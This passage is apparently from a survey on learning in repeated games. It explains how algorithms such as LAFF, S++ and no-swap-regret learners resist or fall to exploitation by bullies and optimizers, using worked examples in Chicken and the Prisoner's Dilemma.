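This simple scheme works well with most counterparts. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) compared 25 algorithms on six measures, and only S++ was among the best on every measure at every game length. It did less well with people, but a version that could exchange simple messages with them doubled the rate of mutual cooperation.

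The follower experts make these algorithms exploitable. In Crandall's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a defector gets 1 from a cooperator, who gets 0. One follower always cooperates while the counterpart defects every second round, so the agent averages 0.3 and the counterpart 0.8. A counterpart that punishes any other arrangement can keep the agent's payoffs low until the agent lowers its aspiration level. This expert then qualifies, and its 0.3 is better than the 0.2 from mutual defection.

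Manipulator's weakness follows from its guarantee. It provably finds nearly the best response to a class of opponents that includes those without memory. A bully that almost always drives straight in Chicken needs no memory, so Manipulator responds by swerving.

### Regret, fair payoffs and enforceability

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF, for "Lead and Follow Fairly", to adapt to several kinds of counterpart without giving in to bullies. They state both aims in terms of regret, the gap between a benchmark and what a player actually earned. Over T rounds, with a benchmark of μ per round and a payoff of r<sub>t</sub> in round t, regret is

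R(T) = Tμ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r<sub>T</sub>).

If regret grows more slowly than T, it is sublinear, and the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to T, it is linear, and the shortfall never goes away. A learner that always swerves for a bully in Chicken has zero regret against a benchmark of 0.25 and linear regret, 0.375 a round, against a benchmark of 0.625. (External, swap and policy regret, which are standard in online-learning theory, are particular choices of benchmark.)

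The benchmark for fairness here is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, this means taking turns.

A leader can insist on these payoffs only if the counterpart would lose by deviating. Let u₂ be the counterpart's average payoff under the solution, s₂ its security value, and r the most it can gain from a single deviation. Suppose the leader responds to a deviation by holding the counterpart to s₂ for K rounds. The solution is ε-enforceable if

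Ku₂ ≥ Ks₂ + r + ε.

Foolproof Cooperative Learning's formula for the length of punishment is based on this condition, with a margin ε added so that deviating is a net loss. Chicken needs no punishment because a driver who departs from the turn-taking immediately loses at least 0.25, so the fair leader in the table above could carry on without punishing. If the ideal solution isn't enforceable within K rounds, LAFF targets the most egalitarian one that is.

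### The non-exploitability condition

The formal condition concerns counterparts with a fixed policy that depends only on the last K rounds. For such a counterpart, let m₁ be the highest average payoff the learner could get against it. Let g₂ be what the counterpart would earn if the learner just played its security strategy, and f₂ its share of the enforceable fair solution. V is a fairness threshold for the learner's payoff, and η is a margin for error. An algorithm is (V, η)-non-exploitable if, whenever

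m₁ < V − η and g₂ > f₂,

the counterpart's regret against the benchmark f₂ + c is at least proportional to T, for every c > 0.

The first inequality holds for counterparts that leave the learner with less than V even if it responds as well as possible. The second holds for those that would profit if the learner played safe. When both hold, the learner must keep the counterpart's long-run average payoff from exceeding its fair share.

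In Chicken with V = 0.625, a driver who always goes straight meets both conditions, so the learner should refuse to swerve for it every time. A driver who copies the learner's previous move doesn't, because the learner can get 0.625 against it by alternating, and the learner should find that response. The condition doesn't protect a driver who plays the best response to the learner's past behaviour. Against this driver, the learner should drive straight every time and get 1, because LAFF also aims for high payoffs.

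The threshold V sets how much the learner will concede. Suppose a counterpart swerves in a third of rounds, chosen by a public signal, and drives straight in the rest. The learner can get 0.5 and the counterpart gets 0.75. A learner with V at 0.625 treats this counterpart as a bully, while a learner with V at 0.5 can accept the arrangement, which is better than a string of crashes. But a principal who knows that V is 0.5 has a reason to deploy this counterpart, because it gains 0.125 more than it would by taking turns. Since the two payoffs in Chicken add up to at most 1.25, lowering V by any amount lets a well-informed bully gain that same amount.

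### How LAFF chooses what to do

LAFF has four experts:

- **Conditional Follower** learns a best response by Q-learning. If its average payoff falls clearly below V, it switches to the Egalitarian Leader's policy.
- **Bully Leader** tries to impose the enforceable outcome that is best for LAFF's own principal.
- **Egalitarian Leader** plays its part of the enforceable fair solution and punishes deviations for as few rounds as will make them unprofitable.
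- **Conditional Maximin** plays the security strategy. If the counterpart earns about its fair share or more against this, it switches to the Egalitarian Leader's policy for the rest of the game.

LAFF tries these in a fixed order that starts with the highest possible reward. Each expert except the last has a target.

| Order | Expert | Target payoff | Target in Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
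| 1 | Conditional Follower | Bully outcome | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Bully outcome | 1 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | Fair solution | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Fair solution | 0.625 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | Security value | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None | None |

After each long block of rounds, LAFF compares the current expert's average payoff with its target, minus an allowance for bad luck and learning time. The allowance shrinks the longer the expert has been in use. If the average is below this reduced target, LAFF moves to the next expert and never goes back.

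Suppose LAFF meets the bully that always drives straight. The Conditional Follower learns that swerving earns 0.25, well below V, and switches to taking turns. This earns 0.125, so LAFF moves on to the Bully Leader, which also drives straight and gets 0. The next three experts all take turns and miss their targets. Finally, Conditional Maximin swerves, finds that the bully is getting 1, and permanently returns to taking turns. Except during the short periods when LAFF is testing it, the bully averages 0.5 or less.

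Against a counterpart that gives in, LAFF stops at the Bully Leader and earns 1 per round, so it can exploit others even though it is non-exploitable itself.

### What the theorem covers

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF has sublinear regret against three classes of counterpart, each with its own benchmark.

| Class | Benchmark for LAFF | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed policy with a memory of K rounds | Best-response payoff | LAFF can get at least V against it |
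| Follower | Bully outcome or fair solution | It accepts either any enforceable deal or nothing below its fair share |
| Anything else | Security value | It earns clearly less than its fair share against the security strategy |

With high probability, LAFF's regret grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>, so its average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T<sup>−1/3</sup>. Halving that shortfall takes about eight times as many rounds. By the same theorem, LAFF is also (V, η)-non-exploitable with high probability if an enforceable fair solution exists.

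The restrictions exclude many cases. In Chicken, the last row of the table covers only counterparts that would drive straight less than about a quarter of the time against a learner that always swerved. The theorem doesn't cover followers whose standard of fairness lies between the two extremes. The first row also requires the counterpart's policy to give every action some probability in every situation, which rules out strict tit-for-tat. Each player must also know the other's payoffs.

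The proof has to leave out bullies because an algorithm can't have low regret relative to the best response against a bully and also deny the bully its profit. In Chicken, the best response to a bully is to swerve, and LAFF gives up 0.125 a round by taking turns instead.

The protection also applies only to bullies with fixed policies and short memories, whereas a trained exploiter could change its behaviour as it learned how LAFF's tests work. DiGiovanni and Tewari say they chose this narrower aim because it is unclear what the best response to such an adaptive algorithm would look like. They also concede that LAFF can punish counterparts that gain nothing from their unfairness and so don't need to be deterred.

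### The tournament

They then ran a round-robin tournament between LAFF and seven other algorithms, including Manipulator, S++, Q-learning and a bully. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the results are averages over 11 games and 50 trials. The table below shows the two principals' payoffs when the first deploys one of four algorithms and the second replies with either a copy or whichever of the eight algorithms earns the second principal the most. The first principal's payoff is listed first.

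| First principal's algorithm | Payoffs against a copy | Second principal's best reply | Payoffs against that reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.83, 0.74 | Bully | 0.68, 0.85 |
| Manipulator | 0.76, 0.71 | Bully | 0.65, 0.77 |
| S++ | 0.75, 0.76 | M-Qubed, another learner | 0.73, 0.81 |
| LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 | LAFF | 0.77, 0.74 |

Within this pool, the deviation gain is 0.11 against Q-learning, 0.06 against Manipulator, 0.05 against S++ and zero against LAFF. A bully that meets LAFF gets 0.61, which is 0.13 less than a copy of LAFF would get. Deterring the bully leaves LAFF with 0.55, less than the 0.68 Q-learning gets by giving in.

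Two copies of LAFF are therefore in equilibrium in this learning game, but the margin is small. M-Qubed gets 0.72 against LAFF, 0.02 less than a copy of LAFF gets, and with the roles reversed the difference is 0.01. None of the other seven algorithms was built to exploit LAFF, so its measured deviation gain of zero is a lower bound on the true gain.

A bully paired with Q-learning is also an equilibrium. But if both principals choose the bully because it has the higher payoff in that pairing, they earn 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that principals would find it easier to settle on LAFF, because they wouldn't have to agree on who leads. In a further simulation, each algorithm was scored by its average payoff in the worse of the two roles, and those with higher scores became more common over time. On average over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population.

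LAFF's regret levelled off in most games, as the theorem predicts, but in three games it kept growing linearly against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. One likely reason is that the switching tests depend on quantities that aren't known in advance, which the experimenters set by tuning on four other games. The required horizon may also be longer than 200,000 rounds. LAFF conditions its policy on recent actions and signals, which creates 64 situations to learn about even with two actions per player and a memory of one round.

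### Why no learner can adapt to everyone

No learner can guarantee a best response to every possible counterpart, so any such guarantee has to restrict which counterparts it covers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a learner can't guarantee the best response to both grim trigger and unconditional cooperation, because it has to defect to tell them apart, and after one defection grim trigger defects forever.

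Powers and Shoham suggest two remedies. One is to consider only counterparts that eventually forgive mistakes, either because they react only to the learner's recent moves or because they always have some chance of playing any action. LAFF's theorem assumes the second condition, but the learner can still face a long wait. If a counterpart that has stopped cooperating offers a fresh start with a probability of one in 10,000 each round, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to distinguish it from a permanent defector. The other remedy is to lower the benchmark to the best average the learner could still achieve after an arbitrary opening.

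Crandall gives a more extreme example, adapted from work by de Farias and Megiddo. The counterpart cooperates for 100 rounds. If the learner's moves in those rounds match a secret sequence, the counterpart keeps cooperating forever. Otherwise, it defects forever. A player who knew the sequence could play it and then defect in every later round for the maximum payoff. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, so a learner that has to guess can guarantee no more than its security value.

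Both examples depend on an unforgiving counterpart. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that forgiveness isn't enough. Their learner, Alice, has a partner, Bob. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if Alice's long-run payoff from sticking with any one option doesn't depend on what she did before, so that no early mistake does permanent harm.

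Earlier guarantees relied on the stronger assumption that some fixed trial period is always long enough to judge an option. Ordinary learners can violate this assumption. If Bob responds to the overall frequencies of Alice's past moves, she needs a longer trial the later she tries an option. After she has made the same move 1,000 times, for example, he may need more than 1,000 rounds of a new one before he changes his behaviour.

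The proof uses a game in which Alice and Bob each pick one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If N = 10 and Bob plays at random, Alice averages 0.1.

Suppose Alice's algorithm always settles on one action eventually. Bob, who knows the algorithm, works out a round by which it will almost certainly have settled if he plays at random until then. From that round on, he matches her whenever she has just played the action she was least likely to have settled on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The chance that she settled on that action is at most one in ten. If she settled on another, she earns 0.1 a round forever, although that action would have earned her 1. Her expected loss is at least about 0.8 a round.

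Now suppose her algorithm never stops switching. Each time she starts a new action, Bob estimates how long she is likely to keep playing it. He plays at random for that long and would match her in every round after that. Any action would eventually bring her 1 a round if she kept to it, but she nearly always switches before he starts matching her. She averages about 0.1 a round, about 0.9 less than she would get by keeping to one action.

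Alice can also leave it to chance whether her algorithm ever settles. Bob then uses whichever of the two strategies hurts her more. In general, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm, some open-ended partner makes its long-run average fall short of the best fixed action by at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ is positive and can be as small as Bob likes. For ten actions this is about 0.32, and it approaches one half as N grows. The second remedy from Powers and Shoham doesn't help, because with an open-ended partner the lower benchmark is no lower.

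For algorithms that may or may not settle, Bob's strategy may be impossible for any computer to carry out. The result therefore leaves open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

It also matters that Bob gets nothing out of this. The proof ignores his payoffs, and if he shared Alice's, he would lose as much as she does. No sensible principal would deploy him. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that partners adapt for a reason, and they sketch two versions of this:

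- **Computational rationality:** Bob's strategy is the simplest of the best responses to his beliefs about Alice. If he were sure that she would always make the same move, he would have no use for a grim trigger, since a strategy without one would be simpler and earn as much.
- **Cognitive hierarchies:** the lowest level contains strategies that never adapt, and those at each higher level are best responses to some belief about the levels below. Alice assumes that Bob's level is no higher than some limit.

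They leave the design of algorithms with guarantees under these assumptions to future work.

### Later answers

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers assumptions of this general kind. Every agent in the population has low regret, and any two agents do about as well together as in some efficient Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. A newcomer can still fail to cooperate with them. For example, the agents may open with a coded series of moves that tells each one what the other wants. If a newcomer gets the code wrong, the others treat it as an impostor and switch to a safe strategy.

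The newcomer therefore needs to watch members of the population play each other first. The number of examples it would need to copy them for a whole game grows exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues show that copying them only until play settles near an efficient outcome, then committing to that outcome, can be enough. A partner with low regret will go along with that outcome or move to one it prefers.

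This works because low-regret partners adjust to a committed counterpart, the same trait that lets a bully exploit them. The approach also measures success by the partner's payoff and doesn't limit what the partner could take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of permanent defectors would meet the definition, since mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single-round game.

Two other papers restrict how sharply counterparts can react. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) finds that learning can take an impractical amount of data even when the counterpart follows a fixed rule with a short memory. Learning becomes feasible if the counterpart responds in similar ways to similar policies, which a counterpart that looks for a secret code does not do. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures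 regret against the best the learner could have done, given how the others would have reacted. Without restrictions, this regret grows linearly in the worst case. Sublinear regret requires limits on how much both sides' strategies depend on the past, and on how often the strategy used for comparison may change.

These conditions make a good response easier to find, but they do nothing to discourage bullies. A driver who always goes straight doesn't react to anything, so they satisfy any limit on how much a counterpart remembers or how sharply it reacts, and the best response is still to swerve.

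Evaluations can miss this problem too. *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Pedersen and Crandall, describes adapting to unknown counterparts with partly conflicting interests as an unsolved problem. Its evaluation scores an agent separately with cooperative and uncooperative counterparts and keeps the lower score, so doing well with one group can't make up for failing with the other. But the score for uncooperative counterparts compares the agent's payoff with the most it could have earned from them, so in Chicken, an agent that always swerved for a bully would get a perfect score.

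## Does low regret protect a learner from manipulation?

Each guarantee in the previous section covers a limited class of counterparts. Online-learning theory, which studies repeated decisions under uncertainty about what comes next, has guarantees against every counterpart, even an optimizer, which knows the learner's algorithm and plans against it. These guarantees don't contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility result, because they use an easier benchmark that ignores how the counterpart would have reacted if the learner had behaved differently.

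### External regret and swap regret

External regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the counterpart. Swap regret uses a more demanding benchmark, which may replace each of the learner's actions with a different one wherever the learner used it. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the counterpart's action in round t, b<sub>t</sub> the learner's action and u the learner's payoff. Then

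external regret = max<sub>b</sub> Σ [u(a<sub>t</sub>, b) − u(a<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>)],

swap regret = max<sub>φ</sub> Σ [u(a<sub>t</sub>, φ(b<sub>t</sub>)) − u(a<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>)],

where the sums run over all rounds and φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

Suppose a learner plays rock for 100 rounds, then paper for 100, then scissors for 100, and its opponent makes the same move every time. All 300 rounds are draws, so the learner earns 0. Any single action would also have earned 0, with 100 wins, 100 losses and 100 draws, so the learner's external regret is 0. But if it had played paper wherever it played rock, scissors wherever it played paper, and rock wherever it played scissors, it would have won every round, so its swap regret is 300.

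An algorithm is "no-regret" if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, no matter what the counterpart does. "No-swap-regret" is the same condition applied to swap regret, and it is a stronger property. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a well-known no-regret algorithm. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηS), where S is the total the action would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. It is one of many "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely play an action whose running total is far below another's.

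### The Stackelberg value

An optimizer's simplest plan is to commit to one strategy and let the learner find its best response. The Stackelberg value, V, is the most an optimizer can earn in a single round this way, if it can randomise and the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. In Chicken, V is 1, because an optimizer that commits to driving straight makes the learner swerve. In a zero-sum game, V is the value of the game.

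Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can earn an average as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner. The optimizer adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly, so that the learner has only one best response, and then plays the adjusted strategy in every round. Any other action now costs the learner a fixed amount each time, so a no-regret learner can choose other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. (The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.)

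### How an optimizer can earn more

Deng and colleagues also constructed a game in which an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value against any mean-based learner. The version below sets one small payoff to 0.01 for convenience. The optimizer's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
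| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, it averages no more than 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest running total, which is roughly what a mean-based algorithm does. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The learner's three actions have the following running totals.

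| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 |

The learner plays Left in the first half. Once the optimizer switches, Left loses its small lead in total payoff within five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total from the first half is so low that it needs the entire second half to catch up. The optimizer collects 2 a round for 495 rounds, so it averages 0.99 a round, compared with its Stackelberg value of 0.

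The learner earns a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 495, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 495 rounds in which the learner played Right.

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show how to use a linear program to calculate the most that any optimizer can earn against any no-regret learner. In this game the maximum is about 1.005 a round, so a single well-timed switch earns nearly that much.

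The learner loses almost nothing from the optimizer's gain here. If the optimizer had committed to a Stackelberg strategy instead, the learner would have earned at most 0.01 a round. In other games the learner loses heavily. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an earlier result on auctions in which a seller takes the whole value of the goods from a bidder that uses such an algorithm, so the bidder gains nothing. It also cites work on contracts in which both sides do better when the learner is manipulable. The harm to the learner therefore has to be measured separately from whether the optimizer beats the Stackelberg value.

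### Why low swap regret prevents this

Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than V in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. They group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer played some mixture of its own actions. If the learner has low swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by playing another action in those rounds. V is the most the optimizer can get from any mixture paired with a best response to it, so the optimizer averages at most about V in these rounds. The same holds for every other group.

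In the example, the opponent played Bottom in every round in which the learner played Right, and the best response to Bottom is Mid. A no-swap-regret learner could not have kept playing Right in those rounds.

Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in two special cases. If the learner has only two actions, external regret covers every replacement rule except exchanging the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements, so low external regret implies low swap regret. In zero-sum games, the learner loses whatever the optimizer gains above the game's value, so the learner's regret limits that gain directly.

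Even in zero-sum games, an optimizer can gain something. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, consider a goalkeeper who learns from a penalty taker's past kicks. The kicker can alternate to exploit how the goalkeeper adjusts, earning a total surplus proportional to √T over T kicks, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy. If the constant of proportionality is 1, that is about 100 extra goals over 10,000 kicks. The average gain per kick approaches zero as T grows.

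Stronger versions of external regret don't always protect a learner from manipulation. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) discusses a standard gradient method that has low external regret over every interval of the game, not just over the whole game. In a game with three actions per player, an optimizer that changes its play at the right moments still averages a payoff of 1/2 against this method, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

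*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as non-manipulability. A learner is non-manipulable if an optimizer, whatever its payoffs, can do about as well with one fixed strategy as with any plan that changes over time. With one learner and one optimizer, a no-regret algorithm is non-manipulable exactly when it is also no-swap-regret.

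It may take a long time for the learner to gain this protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the optimizer's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly as swap regret falls. It also notes that low swap regret isn't enough to protect the learner in games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence.

### Which algorithm is best for the learner?

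The results so far limit what the optimizer earns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues instead compare algorithms by what the *learner* earns when each possible optimizer responds as well as it can. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it never earns the learner noticeably less, whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, and earns the learner noticeably more for at least one set of payoffs.

To simplify the comparison, they describe each algorithm by its "menu". When an optimizer plays against an algorithm for a long time, each pair of actions occurs with some frequency, and these frequencies determine both players' average payoffs. The menu contains every combination of frequencies that an optimizer can bring about, along with all averages of those combinations. A learner that chooses an algorithm is therefore offering the optimizer a menu, and the optimizer picks the combination that gives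 it the highest average payoff.

In some games, another algorithm Pareto-dominates multiplicative weights and its close relatives, but no algorithm Pareto-dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so in the long run an optimizer does equally well against any of them. However, infinitely many other menus are Pareto-optimal, and the algorithm that dominates multiplicative weights is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm.

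Pareto-optimality doesn't settle which algorithm to deploy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner must defect in almost every round. Against an optimizer with the usual payoffs, it gets −2, while tit-for-tat gets −1. Against an optimizer that prefers to cooperate whatever the learner does, it gets 0, while tit-for-tat gets −1. Neither algorithm dominates the other, so the choice depends on which counterparts the principal expects.

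In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) assume that the principal assigns a probability to each of k possible optimizer types, which differ in their payoffs. If the learner must be no-regret, their method computes the best algorithm in polynomial time. This algorithm offers each type an outcome and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the optimizer deviates. Without the no-regret requirement, their method is efficient only if the game or the number of types is small, and they prove that a key step is NP-hard in general.

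Dropping the no-regret requirement can make a large difference. Suppose the learner knows that the optimizer has the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. It could commit to cooperating in every second round as long as the optimizer always cooperates, and to defecting forever otherwise. The optimizer would average −2 whether it accepted or not, so a slightly better offer would persuade it to accept. The learner would then average about −0.5, compared with −2 for any no-regret learner. But an algorithm that makes this offer is a bully, and the best algorithm against optimizers can be a poor choice for self-play. Two copies of this one would clash because neither would always cooperate.

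### How hard is it to find the best exploit?

Even when a learner can be exploited, a good exploit can be hard to compute. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a nearly optimal plan against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. For some games, any such method falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game where a good plan against the learner would reveal a short tour.

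*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to mean-based learners that react quickly enough to differences in running totals. The problem stays hard even if the optimizer can randomise in every round. The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where an optimizer can get within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total by best-responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

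A principal can't rely on this hardness for protection. The results concern the optimal plan in worst-case games, where the number of actions grows with T. In the three-action example above, the optimizer had to switch only once. Assos and colleagues point out that optimizers also have efficient plans for many auctions and contracts.

An optimizer may not need to know a learner's algorithm to manipulate it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that respond only to how often the optimizer has played each action. The paper gives an approximate method for learning to deceive a learner whose rule is unknown, but it also shows that finding a plan within any constant factor of the best is NP-hard against one standard learner of this kind.

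The hardness is another reason to treat a trained exploiter's winnings in a test as only a lower bound on what an exploiter could win. A proof of low swap regret avoids this problem because it covers every plan an exploiter could use.

### Budgets and groups of learners

The theory above treats each round as separate, apart from what the learner remembers. A budget links the rounds, because money that an advertiser spends today is not available tomorrow. Fikioris and colleagues explain that no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. The learner can't know whether better opportunities will come later, so it may spend too early or save too much.

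They show that a learner can still be non-manipulable. Their benchmark is a budgeted Stackelberg value, which allows the optimizer to commit to two phases, such as spending heavily and then frugally, because a player with a budget can gain from such a split. Against their learner, the optimizer's total gain above this benchmark grows no faster than √T. If the optimizer changes strategy only a few times, the learner also has low regret during each stretch between changes.

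The learner forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best response within its budget. It keeps its forecasts accurate on average over the rounds in which it gave the same response. Without budgets, this accuracy would be enough for low swap regret, and therefore low external regret. With budgets, a learner can be non-manipulable and still do badly, because its forecast errors may cancel out while it never discovers an action within its budget. Fikioris and colleagues therefore add a separate correction for errors about costs.

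When several learners face one optimizer, the optimizer may be able to manipulate them as a group even if each learner has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues give the example of sellers in an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them. The sellers choose independently in each round, but their play can still become coordinated over time, as when two sellers both change prices on alternate days.

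Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this if all the learners use them. In each round the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which can be very slow. The paper proves that any efficient algorithms that were jointly non-manipulable and no-regret could also be used to compute Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible in general. If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single player and avoid this slow computation, but competitors may not trust one another enough, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

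### Testing the standard on two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret rules out cooperation. Whatever the counterpart does, a learner earns exactly one point less by cooperating than by defecting, so its external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in all T rounds, so each has an external regret of T.

The Stackelberg standard leads to the same conclusion. Whatever strategy the optimizer commits to, the learner's best response in a single round is to defect, so the optimizer should defect too, and its Stackelberg value is −2. Tit-for-tat fails the standard because it lets the optimizer get −1 per round through mutual cooperation, which is more than the standard allows. Yet each side does one point better per round than it would with a no-swap-regret learner.

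Tit-for-tat fares better here under Collina and colleagues' definition of non-manipulability, but still fails it. With the usual payoffs, an optimizer can't do better in the long run than by always cooperating, which is a fixed strategy. But the definition must hold for every set of payoffs the optimizer might have. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 10 instead of 0, an optimizer could average 3.5 against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, while its best fixed strategy would average only about 1.

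The opposite problem arises in Chicken because a bully there gets exactly the Stackelberg value. A no-swap-regret learner swerves for the bully, which is full protection by the theory's definition. LAFF gives up low regret against such bullies to deter them.

Learners that achieve high welfare in self-play can still be manipulated. Brown and colleagues show that a pair of algorithms can reach any chosen equilibrium from a broad class when they play each other, and still have low regret against everyone else. Each follows an agreed schedule and permanently switches to an ordinary low-regret algorithm if the other departs from the schedule too often. In Chicken, such a pair can take turns swerving without any swap regret, so each earns the fair payoff of 0.625. But if one principal deploys a bully instead, the other's algorithm abandons the schedule and learns to swerve. The bully earns 1,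 so the deviation gain is 0.375.

Two no-swap-regret learners are never in equilibrium in Chicken. Either principal could earn 1 by switching to a bully, and the learners can't both be earning 1 already because their payoffs add up to at most 1.25. Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for almost every game where all the Nash equilibria involve randomising. In these games, at least one principal would gain by replacing its no-swap-regret learner with a commitment to its Stackelberg strategy.

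Low swap regret therefore protects a learner from being led through a sequence of changing strategies, but not from a counterpart that makes one unfair demand and sticks to it. Clifton and Riché's goal requires protection against both.

### Counting the counterpart's reactions

The problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that external regret holds the counterpart's moves fixed. It is calculated as if a tit-for-tat player could have defected throughout and earned 0 a round while the other tit-for-tat player kept cooperating.

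Policy regret replaces this with a comparison in which the counterpart's moves may change. Earlier versions assumed that the environment reacts only to the last few actions, or compared the learner only with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues propose a version for repeated games called Repeated Policy Regret. Let U(σ₁, σ₂) be the learner's total expected payoff when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Then

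Repeated Policy Regret = max U(σ′, σ₂) − U(σ₁, σ₂),

where the maximum runs over a chosen set of alternative strategies σ′. The counterpart's strategy σ₂ stays the same, but the moves it produces depend on what σ′ does.

Over T rounds against tit-for-tat, the best plan earns only one point more than cooperating throughout, by defecting in the last round. So when two tit-for-tat players meet, each has a Repeated Policy Regret of only 1, even though its external regret is T.

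Repeated Policy Regret is closely related to deviation gain. If two copies of an algorithm play each other and σ′ can be any strategy, one copy's Repeated Policy Regret divided by T is the most its principal could have gained per round by deploying a different strategy. Like deviation gain, the measure doesn't reward cooperation as such. Two permanent defectors have a Repeated Policy Regret of zero, because neither could have done better against the other. The measure also doesn't penalise giving in to bullies.

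### What the players may remember

Liu and colleagues use two games to show why no learner can guarantee low Repeated Policy Regret without limits on both the alternative strategies and the counterpart.

In a coin-guessing game, the counterpart always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is right at most half the time. An alternative strategy that could change freely from round to round would be right every time. Low regret is therefore possible only if the alternatives used for comparison change slowly. They must also have imperfect memories, because a fixed strategy that could count the rounds could make the same perfect guesses.

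The counterpart needs a similar limit. In an extended Prisoner's Dilemma, the counterpart opens with one of two signals. In round 2, it copies the learner's first move if it sent one signal and does the opposite if it sent the other. It then repeats its round 2 move forever. A counterpart that knows the learner's strategy can choose the signal that gives the learner at least a 50% chance of facing permanent defection, even though a different first move would have brought permanent cooperation. Limiting the counterpart's memory to one round doesn't help, because it carries the information forward in its own moves.

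Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade. With the last L rounds held fixed, earlier events may change the probability of any action only by a factor between 1 − γ<sup>L+1</sup> and 1/(1 − γ<sup>L+1</sup>), where γ is below 1. Strict tit-for-tat breaks this rule because one defection by the other player changes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. A tit-for-tat player that sometimes moves at random can satisfy the rule if γ is close enough to 1.

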